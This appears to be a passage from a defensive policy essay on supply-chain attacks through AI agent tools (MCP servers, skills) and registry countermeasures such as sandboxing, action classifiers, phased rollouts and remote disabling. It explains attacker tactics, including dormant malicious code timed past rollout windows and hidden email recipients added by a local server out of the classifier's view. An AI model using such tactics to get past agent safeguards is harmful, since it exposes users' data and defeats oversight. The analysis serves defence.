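In SafeDep's demonstration, the malicious package doesn't exist when the scanner examines the skill, so even a better scanner wouldn't find it. The registry's only option is to treat downloading and running outside code as a reason to refuse a skill. This would also affect honest publishers, because many legitimate skills install other software. Such installations accounted for 9% of the findings behind the false alarms that Yang and colleagues analysed.

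Neither study tested whether detectors can spot a suspicious change between two versions of the same skill, which is closer to the patient attacker's case. A scanner that compared versions of postmark-mcp would have had to check one new line instead of a whole program. A long history of honest versions could help because it shows in detail how the tool normally behaves. The attacker's best response is probably to change the tool slowly, which *MCP-38* calls "gradual behavior drift".

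### Narrower permissions

An attack that gets past the scanners does less damage if the tool has little access. A sandbox can limit a document converter to one folder and block its internet access. An attacker who takes over the converter can then damage the documents in that folder but cannot send them anywhere. These limits work equally well whether the attacker patiently built up a trusted publisher account, bought one or stole one.

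A patient attacker can choose a tool that needs wide access to do its job. iRecorder already had a screen recorder's permissions, and postmark-mcp had to be able to send mail. An attacker can also add a feature that justifies asking for more access, as The Great Suspender's new owner did. An update that asks for new access should therefore wait for the user's approval, even if smaller updates install automatically.

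Users weaken these limits to avoid interruptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that examines each action the agent attempts and blocks dangerous ones. In the experiment where people stopped 13.6% of the commands, the classifier stopped 89%. But it checks the agent's call to a tool, not what the tool's program does afterwards. For example, an agent's request to send an email looks normal even if the local server that handles it then adds a hidden recipient. Restricting the server still requires a sandbox.

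### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the registry sends an update first to a small random share of machines, then to the rest in stages, and stops if somebody finds a problem. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes this as a fairer alternative to cooldowns, under which the early users are those who didn't know to wait.

Suppose a tool runs on 100,000 machines. The registry sends each update to 1% of them for the first week, 10% until day 40, and all of them after that. The table shows how many machines receive a malicious update before anyone discovers it, if every machine updates as soon as it can.

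| Time until discovery | Immediate updates | Seven-day cooldown | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8 days | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 33 days | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The cooldown works better than gradual release when outsiders find the attack within a week, but worse when the attack takes about as long to find as the xz backdoor did. Neither helps with an attack that stays hidden for a year. An attacker who knows the schedule can keep malicious code dormant until day 41, though this gives scanners 40 days to find the code. Legitimate improvements also arrive late, so a registry would need a faster route for urgent fixes.

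### Stricter checks for larger installed bases

Existing rules are sometimes looser for publishers with stronger reputations. VS Code waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, but *package managers need to cool down* notes that VS Code skips the wait for Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. These companies are less likely than a stranger to publish malware on purpose. But if an attacker took over one of their accounts, a harmful update would reach users without even that short delay.

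A registry could instead make its checks stricter as a tool gains more installations. The scheme below is an inference from the examples in this and earlier sections, not a policy that a registry has tested.

| Machines with the tool | Checks before an update reaches everyone |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Automated scan |
| 1,000 to 50,000 | Scan, three-day wait, then release to 10% first |
| Over 50,000 | Scan, a person reads the changes, then release over 40 days |

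If the top group had 100 tools and each had a weekly update that took half an hour to read, the reviews would take about 217 hours a month. Reviewing every newcomer in the earlier 90-day example took 516 hours and covered far fewer machines.

Attackers could stay below the limits by running many small tools, but they would need at least a hundred to reach 100,000 machines without facing any check beyond a scan. An attacker with a single target would need only one tool. The registry should therefore also apply the stricter checks to tools with unusually wide access, even those with only forty users.

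### Delisting and disabling

When a registry delists a tool after an attack, new installations stop, but existing copies keep running unless something also disables them.

npm can delist quickly, as the 3.1-hour median for stolen accounts shows, but it cannot remove a package from a user's machine. Google can disable a malicious extension in browsers that already have it. On Android, Google Play Protect can disable or remove a harmful app. Microsoft keeps a list of malicious VS Code extensions, which the editor uninstalls automatically.

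Registries for agent tools are more like npm. Deleting an entry from the official MCP registry doesn't remove the package from npm or shut down the remote server, and delisting a skill from ClawHub doesn't delete its folder from the user's disk.

Copies of a package can also outlast the original. Go, a programming language, usually fetches packages through a proxy that stores its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious Go packages often remained available on the proxy long after their source had disappeared from GitHub. It counted at least 1,577 that had reached the proxy before GitHub stopped showing them. Marketplaces that copy entries from the official MCP registry could likewise keep listing malicious tools if they don't also copy its removals.

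A registry could disable installed tools by publishing a signed list of banned versions and server addresses, which the program running the agent would check before each use. If the program downloaded the list once a day, a banned tool would keep running for another twelve hours on average, about four times as long as the typical stolen-account attack had already lasted. The tool must have no control over this check, since The Great Suspender's harmful release apparently switched off its own updates.

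Remote disabling also creates a danger, because a false alarm about a popular tool would stop work on every machine that uses it, and someone who broke into the registry could do this deliberately. The registry could require two people to approve each ban, and let users restore a tool after reading the reason for the ban.

Disabling a tool doesn't undo what it has already done. Some GlassWorm updates installed a second extension, which would remain after the first was removed. Stolen passwords keep working until their owners change them, so a removal notice should list everything the tool could read. The registry can also act only after someone notices the attack. Clean Master had been able to spy on its users for more than a year before it was discovered, and Google could not have prevented that by disabling every copy immediately after the discovery.
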